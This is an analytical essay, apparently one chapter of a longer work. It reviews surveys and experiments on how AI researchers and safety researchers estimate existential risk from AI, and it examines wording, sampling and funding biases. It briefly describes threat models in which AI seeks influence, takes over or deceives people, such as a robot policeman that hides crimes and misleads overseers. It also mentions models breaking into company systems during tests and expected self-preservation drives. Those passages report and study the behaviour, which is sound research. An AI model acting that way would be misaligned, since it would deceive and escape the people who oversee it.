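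Grace has several reasons to think that nothing like this happened. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the final page, so few people gave up when they came to the questions about extinction. Safety researchers were probably keener than others to take part, but only 10.3% of respondents said the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs. Her best evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had given those impacts little or very little thought.

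That check doesn't cover people who have thought about AI risk, consider it nonsense and refuse to take part for that reason. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that such people might make up about 10% of those who didn't respond, though she doubts the figure is that high. Suppose it is 10%, all of them would have answered below 5%, and the other non-respondents resemble the respondents. The share of the field giving 5% or more would then fall only from 50% to about 46%.

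She also found that women were about two thirds as likely to respond as researchers in general, and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to respond, but those who did gave higher estimates of the risk, so correcting for their lower response rate would raise the survey's overall estimate.

Less is known about who ignored UCL's invitation. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that people interested in such questions are unlikely to represent the field perfectly. The survey was available only in English, and it provides less evidence about researchers at companies because 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations.

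People who choose to attend an event on AI risk are a much less representative sample. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the Harvard audience's far higher estimates partly to self-selection. But the organisers had also changed the wording, offered ranges instead of a blank box, and asked the question more than two years later, so nobody can tell how much each difference contributed. Surveys of people who already work on AI safety also have a self-selection problem if readers treat them as evidence about the whole field.

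### How wording changes the answer

The order of questions can create a framing effect. If a survey opens with human extinction, respondents may still be thinking about it when they estimate how badly AI could turn out. AI Impacts asked half of its respondents about risks such as misinformation and inequality before mentioning extinction. That doesn't remove the effect of order, but it means that not all respondents started with extinction in mind.

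The definition of the event matters more. AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three questions about the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The first was about "future AI advances" as the cause, the second added a deadline of 100 years, and the third was about a narrower cause, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The median answer was 5% for the first two and 10% for the third.

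Those answers can't all be right, because a catastrophe caused by people losing control of AI is also one caused by AI advances, and so can't be more probable. Respondents were randomly assigned to different versions of the question, so differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the result. Naming a cause may have made the catastrophe easier to imagine. The median was 5% with or without the deadline, which suggests either that researchers think nearly all the danger falls within the next century or that many of them paid little attention to the date.

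The jump in the median from 5% to 10% looks bigger than it is, because respondents tend to choose round numbers. If 49 out of 100 respondents answer 10% or more and the rest answer 5% or less, the median is 5%. If two of those who answered 5% say 10% instead, the median rises to 10%. The share of respondents who gave at least 10% is more informative. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI? (2025)* puts it at 37.8% to 51.4%, depending on the question.

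In some questions, AI Impacts also told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence, a machine able to outperform people at every task, would eventually exist. A researcher who thinks there is a 50% chance that anyone will ever build one, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if somebody does, should answer 10% with that assumption. Unless she also fears catastrophes from weaker AI, she should answer 5% without it, so a newspaper that reports the 10% as her overall estimate doubles it.

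Wording also affects predicted dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis (2026)* reports that the researchers in the 2023 survey gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, but that answers to such questions vary substantially with how they are framed.

The format of the answer can change estimates greatly. In another study, which AI Impacts discusses, people first read examples of rare events, including that lightning kills one person in 300,000, and then stated the probability of extinction as "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than with the usual question. A change of that size would turn 5% into something like one in ten million.

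Grace replies that someone who thinks the chance is one in a million but feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. She also notes that if the high numbers were a careless mistake, researchers who have thought a lot about the subject should give lower figures than those who haven't, but their figures are similar or slightly higher. These are good reasons not to replace the 5% with one in ten million. But if a few examples can change people's answers that much, many of them probably didn't have a settled estimate. Until somebody repeats the experiment on AI researchers, the 5% is best read as a sign that many of them don't dismiss the risk.

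In UCL's own survey, researchers' answers depended on whether they chose from a list or wrote an answer themselves. Asked to select ways in which AI could harm people's lives, they most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. When they had to write down their single biggest worry, misinformation was still near the top, but only 4.0% mentioned privacy, 1.1% training data and 0.9% fraud. A list reminds people of problems they wouldn't have thought of, and they can easily tick several.

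Agreeing with a statement is easier still. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that 78% of the experts surveyed agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Someone could agree with that while putting the risk at 1% and worrying most about fake news.

### The MIT study and its definition of catastrophe

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds, so they can correct misunderstandings without simply following whoever is most senior. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds with 272 experts in late 2025, covering 24 AI risks. For 18 of them, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe within five years was at least 10% if companies and governments carried on as they were. If companies and governments took practical,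 affordable precautions, the average estimate was still above 5% for all 24.

These figures seem far more alarming than a 5% chance of extinction with no deadline, mainly because the study sets a low bar for catastrophe. A million deaths, a $100 billion loss or comparable damage to things like privacy or democracy would qualify. By Carlsmith's comparison, $100 billion is less than Hurricane Katrina cost. Treating that loss as equivalent to a million deaths also values each life at $100,000, far less than rich countries' governments use when they decide whether a safety measure is worth the money.

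The low threshold helps explain some otherwise strange results. Even with precautions, the experts gave environmental harm a 12% chance of becoming catastrophic by 2030, and inequality and unemployment an 11% chance. Either could plausibly cost the world economy $100 billion without endangering civilisation.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have concentrated on financial loss because it is easy to quantify, and that the thresholds may not be equivalent. Permanent authoritarian rule, for instance, was in the same top category as a million deaths, though they suggest it might be closer to a hundred million. A 10% estimate could therefore refer to an expensive accident or to permanent authoritarian rule. They also compare their results with forecasting tournaments, in which the estimates for 2030 were only 0.01% to 0.35%. In the tournament they name, an event had to kill about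 800 million people to count. The forecasters were also different people, so the stricter definition may not explain the whole gap.

Small changes to the severity scale could alter the count of 18 by moving individual risks above or below 10%. The experts never estimated the combined probability of at least one catastrophe by 2030. It can't be calculated by treating the 18 risks as independent, which would give 85%, because the risks overlap.

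The choice of experts may also have raised the numbers. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes a panel that included risk specialists from banks and other large companies, staff at government AI safety institutes, professors and policymakers. The experts rating each risk specialised in it, and people who specialise in a danger probably take it more seriously than people who chose to study something else.

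Comparing the risks with each other avoids some of these problems, because the experts rated them all on the same scale. Four of the five risks they rated most severe resemble those in the arguments about misaligned AI, misuse, competition and concentrated power, and the fifth was false information. But the five average ratings all fell between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale, so the study gives almost no reason to rank one of these risks above another.

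### The case against AI Impacts' survey

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collects the main complaints about the 2023 survey. One is that AI Impacts has received funding from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, which also support work on existential risk. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, said that people were increasingly reluctant to let effective altruists set the agenda for AI.

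Grace answers in the *FAQ* that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone. Much of the money goes to respondents, which raises the response rate and makes the sample more representative. She thinks it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then feel obliged to add it back. She also told Scientific American that she had written one of the best pieces on why AI might not drive humanity extinct.

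This is a good answer to the suspicion that she rigged the survey, but it doesn't address the subtler worry that an organisation's interests affect which questions it asks. AI Impacts cares about extinction and asked about it, and newspapers then reported the answer. Similarly, the UCL team, which studies responsible innovation, expected talk of existential risk to be out of line with researchers' views and asked a question that could show this. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the MIT study and reviewed its design. In all three cases, the source of funding is a reason to check the methods, which the teams have described in enough detail for others to criticise.

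The complaints about framing are more serious. Dietterich said that many of the questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that almost any answer to those that assumed high-level machine intelligence could support alarming conclusions. His claim goes too far, because a median of zero would have been hard to use that way. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher who took part and later regretted it, objected that the survey asked about extinction without saying how it would happen. His objection is harder to answer, because without a stated mechanism nobody can tell whether a respondent who wrote 5% was thinking of a plausible threat model or the plot of a film.

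O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for predictions, because doing so treats them as having special knowledge of the future and hides their uncertainty. Grace agrees that the forecasts are unreliable but gives two reasons for collecting them. People used to say that nobody who worked in AI was worried about extinction, and the survey shows that this is false. Governments also have to assume something about the future when they decide whether to regulate AI, and she would rather they knew researchers' guesses than relied on unstated ones. Both reasons are reasonable as long as nobody treats the 5% as a measurement of the danger.

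There is also a dispute about who counts as an AI researcher. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that AI Impacts left out the leading AI ethics conferences. She also suspected that junior people, who get less email, were more likely to reply. Including ethics researchers would probably have added more people mainly concerned with present harms, though not necessarily people who think extinction is less likely.

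Grace also acknowledges that nobody knows what catastrophe the respondents had in mind. Her question combined extinction with disempowerment, and some people wrote about other outcomes. Headlines that reported the result as "a 5% chance of extinction" claimed more than the researchers had said.

### What researchers have said since

The median answer to AI Impacts' questions about extremely bad outcomes has been 5% or 10% in every published round since 2016. Grace ran another round in 2024 and wrote in October 2025 that the results were "coming soon", but AI Impacts still listed none on its blog in January 2026.

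The available figures are therefore old for such a fast-moving field. Tech Brew (2025) pointed out that the researchers UCL surveyed had answered before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before replying. They also answered two years before AI models broke into real companies' systems during tests.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a more recent survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. A researcher could hold that view out of worry about extinction, unemployment or cyberattacks, so the result doesn't show whether the median estimate has risen above 5%.

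In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier (2026)*, which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. It warns of a real risk that capabilities will outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. The signatories include the chief scientist of OpenAI, so concern about losing control extends to people who build the most advanced models. But the signatories chose to take part, and the petition doesn't record how many of their colleagues read it and disagreed.

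## Surveys of safety researchers on which scenarios are likely

Most people who work on AI safety chose the job because they take the risk seriously, so it would not be surprising if they thought catastrophe was fairly likely. Asking which catastrophe they expect is more informative, because they know the threat models well enough to compare them. If nearly all of them named the same one, that would be a reason to examine it first, but their answers differ.

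### Five scenarios and "other"

The most detailed survey is now six years old. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) reports what 75 prominent researchers in AI safety and governance thought in August 2020. The survey went to 135 people at organisations such as the Future of Humanity Institute, Open Philanthropy and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. 56% of them responded, a far higher rate than in the surveys of the wider field.

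The team asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and then to give the probability that each of five scenarios was the cause. The answers are therefore conditional shares. In slightly simplified form, the scenarios were:

- **Superintelligence.** A single AI with hostile goals quickly becomes capable enough to dominate the world.
- **Influence-seeking AIs.** Training accidentally produces many AIs that seek influence, and people go extinct or lose all control once those AIs are capable enough.
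- **Easily measured goals.** AIs pursue what is easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some of their influence over the future.
- **War.** Developments in AI lead to or worsen a war between humans, which causes the catastrophe.
- **Misuse.** Somebody causes the catastrophe by deliberately misusing AI, outside a war of that kind.

The scenarios about influence-seeking and easily measured goals come from an essay by Paul Christiano. In *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, the blogger Scott Alexander illustrated the problem of easily measured goals with a robot policeman told to reduce the crime rate. The robot makes crimes as hard to report as possible, then deceives anyone who might close the loophole.

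The median share for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for a sixth option, "other scenarios", was 20%. Alexander had expected war and misuse to get the largest shares, since people could kill one another with AI well before anyone built a superintelligence, and was surprised that the shares were so even.

### Why similar medians can hide disagreement

Most respondents thought some scenarios were more likely than others. An even spread of probability over the six options would give each about 17%, but 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three of the scenarios. Every scenario also had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more.

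If six researchers each gave 50% to a different option and 10% to each of the other five, the median for every option would be 10%, because only one researcher gave it more. The medians would be equal even though no two researchers agreed about the most likely cause. They would also add up to only 60%, although each researcher's answers add up to 100%. The medians in the real survey also add up to less than 100%.

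To measure the disagreement, the team calculated how far the average answer was from the mean for each option. The distance was between 9 and 18 percentage points. For comparison, they imagined six equally large camps that were each certain of a different option. The mean for every option would then be 16.7%. One sixth of the respondents would be 83.3 points away from it, and the other five sixths would be 16.7 points away:

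(1/6 × 83.3) + (5/6 × 16.7) ≈ 28 points

The distance would be zero if everyone gave the same answers, so the real respondents were between a third and two thirds of the way to complete polarisation. The six imaginary researchers who each favour a different option at 50% would score 11, near the lower end of the real range.

Some of this spread may be noise. Respondents rated their confidence from 0, for answers chosen at random, to 6, for answers they were as sure of as the odds on a fair die. The median rating was 2. People that unsure might give noticeably different numbers if surveyed again a month later, so the results probably overstate how much their settled opinions differ. The survey asked respondents to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour, so the low confidence doesn't come from people who had never considered the question.

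Alexander, who had seen the unpublished full paper, noticed a slight tendency for people to worry most about scenarios related to their own work. Those in government and policy gave higher figures for war and misuse, and those in technical work gave higher figures for failures to solve hard technical problems. He said the difference was roughly 15% versus 10%. A survey taken at a single moment can't show whether people choose to work on what they already think is likely or whether years of working on a problem make it seem more likely.

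### The decline of the classic scenario

Sixty-nine percent of respondents said they had lowered their estimate of how likely the "Superintelligence" scenario was since their first year in the field. This is the best available evidence of how many researchers had, like Garfinkel, moved away from the original case for AI risk by 2020.

But estimates can fall without anyone finding a flaw in Bostrom's argument. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett point out that respondents may have come to think that other catastrophes would happen first. A scenario's conditional share can also fall while its own probability stays the same. Suppose a researcher in 2015 gives the superintelligence scenario an 8% chance and all other AI catastrophes 2%, which makes its share 80%. By 2020 she has read about influence-seeking AIs and AI-related war, and she raises her estimate for the other catastrophes to 8%. The share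 of superintelligence falls to 50%, although she still gives it an 8% chance.

The 69% figure also depends on respondents' memory of what they used to believe, and it excludes anyone who stopped believing in the scenario and left the field.

Respondents were still concerned about misaligned AI in general. The median respondent attributed a total of 50% of the risk to superintelligence, influence-seeking AIs and easily measured goals. Alexander reports that the median estimate of the overall risk was about 10%, with individual answers from 0.1% to 100%. Someone who gave both median answers would put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI at about 5%.

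### What the respondents may have been answering

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett claim little precision for their results. They say they would do many things differently if they ran the survey again, and in a discussion with readers they called the results only "signposts" to the scenarios people found most plausible.

The scenarios overlapped. A war might start because one country's influence-seeking AI provoked it, and respondents could reasonably have classed that as either war or influence-seeking AI. The team knew about this problem before the survey went out. *Lessons learned running the survey on AI existential risk* (Clarke, 2021) describes about ten trial runs in which a tester completed the survey aloud while the team listened. The team would make the scenarios mutually exclusive at one tester's request, and the next tester would ask them to undo the change.

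The definition of an AI catastrophe was also broader than many respondents may have realised. It covered any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A reader pointed out that this seemed to include a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-behaved AI would have prevented had one been built by then. The team replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have made this clear. Nobody knows how many respondents counted these cases along with disasters caused by AI.

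The large share for "other scenarios" is hard to interpret for a related reason. Some respondents described their scenarios, most of which had no public write-up. The list also had no separate entry for an AI-enabled human takeover, so Mara's current worry would have gone under misuse, together with terrorists and engineered viruses, or under "other".

The team also analysed the data without preregistration, so they had not committed to hypotheses and methods in advance. Clarke admits that they mostly hoped to find something interesting in the data, and that their first written conclusions turned out to be flawed. This matters more for the interpretation than for basic figures, such as a median of 10%, which can be reported without a preregistered hypothesis.

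These problems of definition remain. *Solving the Right Problem*, a project by Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and Future of Life Institute to review existing threat models, notes that the field still has no consolidated overview of them. Without one, researchers who give different probabilities for "misuse" may only be defining the word differently.

More recent evidence suggests that experts still don't agree on a main threat. Saeri and colleagues asked experts, a broader group than safety researchers, to choose their top three concerns from 24 risks. Of these experts, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% chose the centralisation of power, and 21.6% chose AI systems with dangerous capabilities. If they had chosen at random, each risk would have received 12.5%, so even the most common choice was only about twice as common as chance would predict.

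### Bensinger's survey

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, ran a much shorter survey in May 2021. He sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. The median estimate was a 20% chance that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research, and a 30% chance that it would be drastically worse because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended.

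The 30% is odd, because the 2020 survey had a median of 10% for AI catastrophes of every kind, including war and misuse. Bensinger warned that people with certain views may have been more likely to reply, and that respondents may have been influenced by knowing he thought the risk was high. Some had also followed the online argument that prompted him to run the survey. MIRI's staff were much more pessimistic than everyone else, with a median of 70% on the question about AI systems' behaviour. They made up 19% of the respondents who named an employer, compared with 2% in the 2020 survey. But the median among people who named a different employer was still 26%, so MIRI's staff account for little of the gap.

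The answer format may explain more of the difference. Respondents in 2020 chose from a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which could have made low answers seem normal, while Bensinger's respondents supplied their own numbers. Bensinger had expected even more concern than he found. He predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five organisations would put the risk from too little technical research above 10%, but only 11 of the 19 who replied did so.

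### The 2026 summit

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security surveyed people about to attend. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs the event for people who work on existential risk. The published results cover the 59 respondents who agreed to share their answers.

The respondents' median probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. Respondents again disagreed about what they were estimating. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of a kind of permanent disempowerment that might not make the future bad. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it.

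The surveys differ too much for a comparison of their results to show that the field has become more worried.

| | Clarke, Carlier and Schuett | Bensinger | Summit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | August 2020 | May 2021 | February 2026 |
| Respondents | 75 of 135 invited | 44 of about 117 invited | 59 attendees who agreed to share their answers |
| Median risk | 10% | 20% and 30% for two narrower dangers | 25% |
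| Deadline | None | None | 2100 |
| Question about scenarios | Share of each, given a catastrophe | None | Which risks need more resources |

The organisers asked whether the community working on existential risk should, "on the current margin", direct more or fewer resources to various risks, not how likely each scenario was. Answers ran from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). AI-enabled human takeover had the highest average, at +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents (73%) wanted more or much more effort on it. Work on "better futures", roughly how good the future will be if humanity survives, averaged +0.51. Misaligned AI takeover averaged −0.14.

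The last figure drew attention because misaligned AI is the problem the field began with, but the lean is very slight. If all 59 people answered, their scores added up to about −8, so the average would have been about zero if eight of them had each answered one step higher.

Respondents were also more divided than the average suggests. Their answers varied with when they expected artificial general intelligence, which the survey defined as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Those who expected it by 2032 leaned towards more resources for misaligned takeover, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards fewer. The published results don't explain why. Perhaps the first group doubts that researchers will solve alignment in time, and the second thinks that current efforts will probably be enough.

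Respondents may have wanted more work on human takeover without thinking it more likely than a takeover by misaligned AI. One wrote that all the issues deserved much more support, and that their answers reflected which ones seemed most neglected. Another favoured work on human takeover partly because politicians and the public might find that threat easier to understand.

### The dispute over the summit's results

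One critic argued that the survey worked like an echo chamber. The organisers had invited people who mostly shared a set of views, then put memos by some of the group's most prominent members on the reading list. Several of those memos called for more work on human takeover. The survey found that attendees wanted more work on human takeover, and the published summary described the attendees as "leaders and key thinkers" in the field.

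An organiser conceded that some of the talks and the most popular memos had emphasised human takeover, and that some people had answered the survey after reading those memos. But the organisers had chosen which memos to highlight only at the start, and soon began ranking them by attendees' votes. Memos about the risks from aligned AI did well in the voting, while some of the organisers' own early choices did not. The organiser also thought that many people had probably completed the survey before reading any memos, but did not have full data on the timing.

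The memos alone probably don't explain the result. To account for the majority, they would have to have persuaded at least 14 of the 43 people who wanted more work on human takeover. That isn't impossible, but many of these people think about such questions for a living and would already have had opinions. The votes are weak evidence either way, because people may vote for a memo that persuaded them or for one that says what they already thought.

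The choice of whom to invite is a bigger problem. The critic guessed that the people invited represented about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. If that is right, and 73% of that part of the field wants more work on human takeover, the share of the whole field that wants it could be anywhere from 22% to 92%, depending on what the other 70% thinks.

The organiser accepted that the guests shared certain views, and thought this was fair for an event about existential risk. Another commenter objected that several other groups also care about existential risk, and listed MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development, academic machine learning researchers, people who study interactions among many AIs and institutions, and a group around Anthropic. An attendee estimated that about two and a half of these five groups were decently represented.

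The commenter also objected to the word "leaders", because the event mixes people with very different amounts of influence. CEA's *Summit on Existential Security 2023* supports this objection. It describes an earlier edition as an invitation-only event for about 160 people, meant to connect people who work directly on the problems with those who support them, for example by making grants, rather than to gather those doing the most valuable work.

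The critic also objected to the phrase "on the current margin". Some respondents may have assumed a fixed budget, so that more for one risk meant less for another, while others may have assumed a growing budget and voted for everything they thought worthwhile. People with the same opinion could therefore give different answers. For example, someone who wants more work on both kinds of takeover, but especially on human takeover, might answer +2 for human takeover and +1 for misaligned takeover if they assumed a growing budget, but +1 and −1 if they assumed a fixed one.

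The ambiguity makes it hard to conclude anything from the minus sign in −0.14. The field's supposed turn away from misaligned AI could come entirely from respondents who assumed a fixed budget and had to take the money from somewhere. The order of the two risks is more reliable, because human takeover ranks higher on either reading. Most of these 59 people probably thought human takeover was getting too little attention compared with misaligned takeover, though that doesn't settle how funding should change.

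### The question about motives

Neither Bensinger nor the summit's organisers asked people why they had taken up the work. Mara could have answered truthfully in 2020 that she thought the superintelligence scenario was less likely than she once had, and in 2026 that she wanted more work on human takeover, without revealing that an argument about a badly specified goal had brought her into the field.

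Clarke, Carlier and Schuett tried to find out what motivated their respondents. They divided the arguments into "general" and "specific" ones, a distinction that *General vs specific arguments for the longtermist importance* (Clarke, 2021) explains. A specific argument, such as Bostrom's, describes how AI would cause a catastrophe. A general argument might be only that transformative AI could plausibly arrive this century, and that shaping it would then be one of the best ways to improve the long-term future. Clarke thought the general case was the strongest available, but that introductory courses usually taught something more specific about alignment.

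Clarke reports that some respondents rejected the distinction in the question and others didn't understand it, so the team couldn't draw clear conclusions about respondents' motives.

A reader of Clarke's article on the distinction raised a problem that a better survey question would also have to address. The reader imagined Alice, a safety researcher, persuading Bob that AI will have a huge impact and that people should start dealing with it now. Bob agrees and starts to worry about racial discrimination and military AI. Alice then tells him that the important thing is to make sure AIs pursue the goals people intended, so he goes to work on training AI with human feedback. The reader thinks Alice has tricked Bob into that work without giving him a reason for it. If a survey asked Bob what motivates him, he could name the general argument, which is why he cares about AI, or the alignment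 problem, which is what he works on. He might never have assessed for himself the case for working on alignment.

Clarke replied that a general argument can reasonably persuade someone to enter the field, as long as they then think carefully about what could go wrong and how to prevent it. On that view, a researcher needs at least two reasons, one for working on AI at all and another for choosing a particular problem, and asking a single question about motivation mixes them up.

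Clarke came to think that people's motives were too idiosyncratic to fit a few categories that made sense to everyone, and that the team should have seriously considered interviews. An interviewer can clear up a misunderstood question on the spot and ask how someone reached their view. Because there were only 135 people to contact, Clarke thought interviewing a good share of them might even have taken less time than perfecting the survey.

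## Experiments and structured debates on what changes minds

Some experiments compare people's estimates before and after they read an argument, so the results don't depend on anyone's memory of what persuaded them. Hardly any of the participants in these experiments so far have been safety researchers. Other teams have brought together people who already disagreed and observed whether weeks of debate changed their minds.

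### One argument at a time

In 2024 AI Impacts tested its list of ten arguments on the American public. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes its four polls of about 570 people in total, 500 of them in the main one. Each person estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and then estimated the likelihood again.

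In the main poll, 65% of people gave the same estimate twice, 20% (about 100 people) raised theirs and 15% (about 75) lowered it. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points. If reading an argument had no effect and people were equally likely to change their estimate in either direction, the groups who raised and lowered theirs would still differ in size by at least this much about 7% of the time.

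In the first poll, which listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates rose overall. One commenter found it embarrassing that a list of objections could reverse the result, but this needn't be irrational. Most people have presumably heard that AI might destroy humanity, if only from films, and the objections may have been the only part that was new to them.

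The ratings are harder to defend. As a control, AI Impacts included an eleventh argument that had the same introduction about a threat to humanity as the others but argued only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. Perhaps many of them weren't reading closely. A commenter on *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* suggested, more charitably, that it is a good argument that AI will contribute to music, and that people weren't asked what else it was compelling for. Either way, the ratings don't measure how well an argument supports the conclusion that AI is dangerous. For example, one person gave an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate of the risk from 26% to zero.

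The appeal to expert opinion did worst at raising estimates, although people often use it in public to justify concern about AI. This is probably because it gave 5% as an example of the probability that experts put on human extinction, while the people polled had started with a median of 11% and an average of 24%. Someone who thinks the chance is 24% and learns that experts say 5% has good reason to lower their estimate. The same argument might have raised the estimate of someone who started at 1%.

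So an argument can lower people's estimates because they have understood it, and its rank depends partly on what the audience already believed. The rest of the ranking is also a poor guide to how strong the arguments are. The argument from competition was among the least persuasive, though competition has better present evidence than the other threat models. Arguments about people misusing AI, people choosing bad futures with it, and the speed of change were the most persuasive, and ranked above those about hostile machines. However, the poll split 500 people among eleven arguments, or about 45 for each. At the overall rates, nine of those 45 would raise their estimates and seven would lower them, so a repeat of the poll could easily produce a different order.

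The answer format also affected the results. People who used a slider changed their estimates more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to select the same number twice. Initial estimates, given before reading anything, were substantially lower among people who chose from buttons, perhaps because buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable.

### Headlines and a lecture

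Some critics have the opposite worry, that messages about extinction distract people from the harms AI does now. Swoboda and colleagues looked for this effect in politicians' actions and found little sign of it. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, looked for it in 10,800 members of the public, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. In three experiments, some people saw five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others saw five about its present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group saw none.

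The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms. In the second experiment, readers of these headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple hypotheses, and it disappeared in the third and largest experiment. All the groups in that experiment thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

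This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about biased software or lost jobs. It is weaker evidence about institutions, because participants rated each kind of risk separately and could raise one rating without lowering another, while editors have limited space and funders have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people attribute human qualities to AI, lists funding, agenda-setting and regulators' attention among the questions that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open.

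A live event changed people's estimates of AI risk more than a page of text did. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a Harvard event where Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a short talk and a Harvard physicist then put objections to him in a longer conversation. Of the 89 people who answered the survey both before and after, 29 raised their estimates and 6 lowered them. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

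The study had no comparison group, and people who have just spent an hour with a speaker may feel some pressure to agree. Soares and the physicist also wrote the paper about it. Another 40 people completed only the first survey, and if some of them left because they were unimpressed, the true rise was smaller.

Of the 15 people who had previously heard a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the 10 who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and 2 lowered them. Experts may have spotted weaknesses in the arguments that newcomers missed. They may also have heard all the arguments years earlier and already accounted for them, so even excellent arguments would have given them no reason to change their estimates.

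### What AI researchers like to read

*What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Gates and Burns, 2022) asked 28 machine learning researchers to read or watch eight introductions to AI safety and rate each one on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. Jacob Steinhardt's blog posts on how AI systems change as they grow ranked first, and a talk by Joe Carlsmith on his power-seeking argument ranked last.

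The survey suggests, but can't quite establish, that a strong argument failed to persuade. Carlsmith's argument is the most carefully stated version of the case for misaligned takeover, but everyone saw the material in the same order, with Carlsmith's talk fourth of eight, and knew who had written each piece. Gates's talk came second, and its viewers knew that Gates was running the survey and hadn't paid them yet.

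Gates and Burns also didn't ask whether anything had changed the researchers' minds. Readers discussing *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* pointed out that Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk. One guessed that a typical researcher would enjoy the posts and continue their career as before. This fits the researchers' own comments. Several disliked philosophical approaches and any emphasis on existential risk, and wanted more empirical evidence, so they seem to have objected to the conclusion as well as the presentation.

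The readers then disagreed about what to do with such results. One suggested starting with uncontroversial material, so that people would think about the subject and perhaps reach the worrying conclusions themselves. Another was alarmed at choosing arguments because they convince people, since that would work equally well if the arguments were false. The first replied that nobody should say anything untrue, and that sceptics were welcome to use the same approach on him. Honest people on both sides can choose a sensible place to start, but if researchers keep whichever arguments recruit best, after a few years they will have no particular reason to trust the persuasive arguments that remain.

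### Familiarity and concern

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field surveyed AI experts to find out why they disagree. He emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine learning conference, and received 111 responses. Respondents rated how well they knew various technical terms and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI.

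Field concluded that experts fall into two groups, those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent. The first group tends to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. The second group tends to expect advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation, and to think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

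These beliefs are correlated, but only weakly. Field linked two statements when their correlation was at least 0.25, and at 0.25 one answer accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. While 78% of respondents thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both statements. Agreeing with both is reasonable for someone who, for example, thinks the risk is 2% but often hears others put it at 50%.

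Field also found that respondents who knew more safety terms tended to be more worried. The better they knew the term "instrumental convergence", the less they tended to agree that catastrophic risks were overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Another term, "scalable oversight", refers to methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of the respondents who knew it well, 15% thought people could always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

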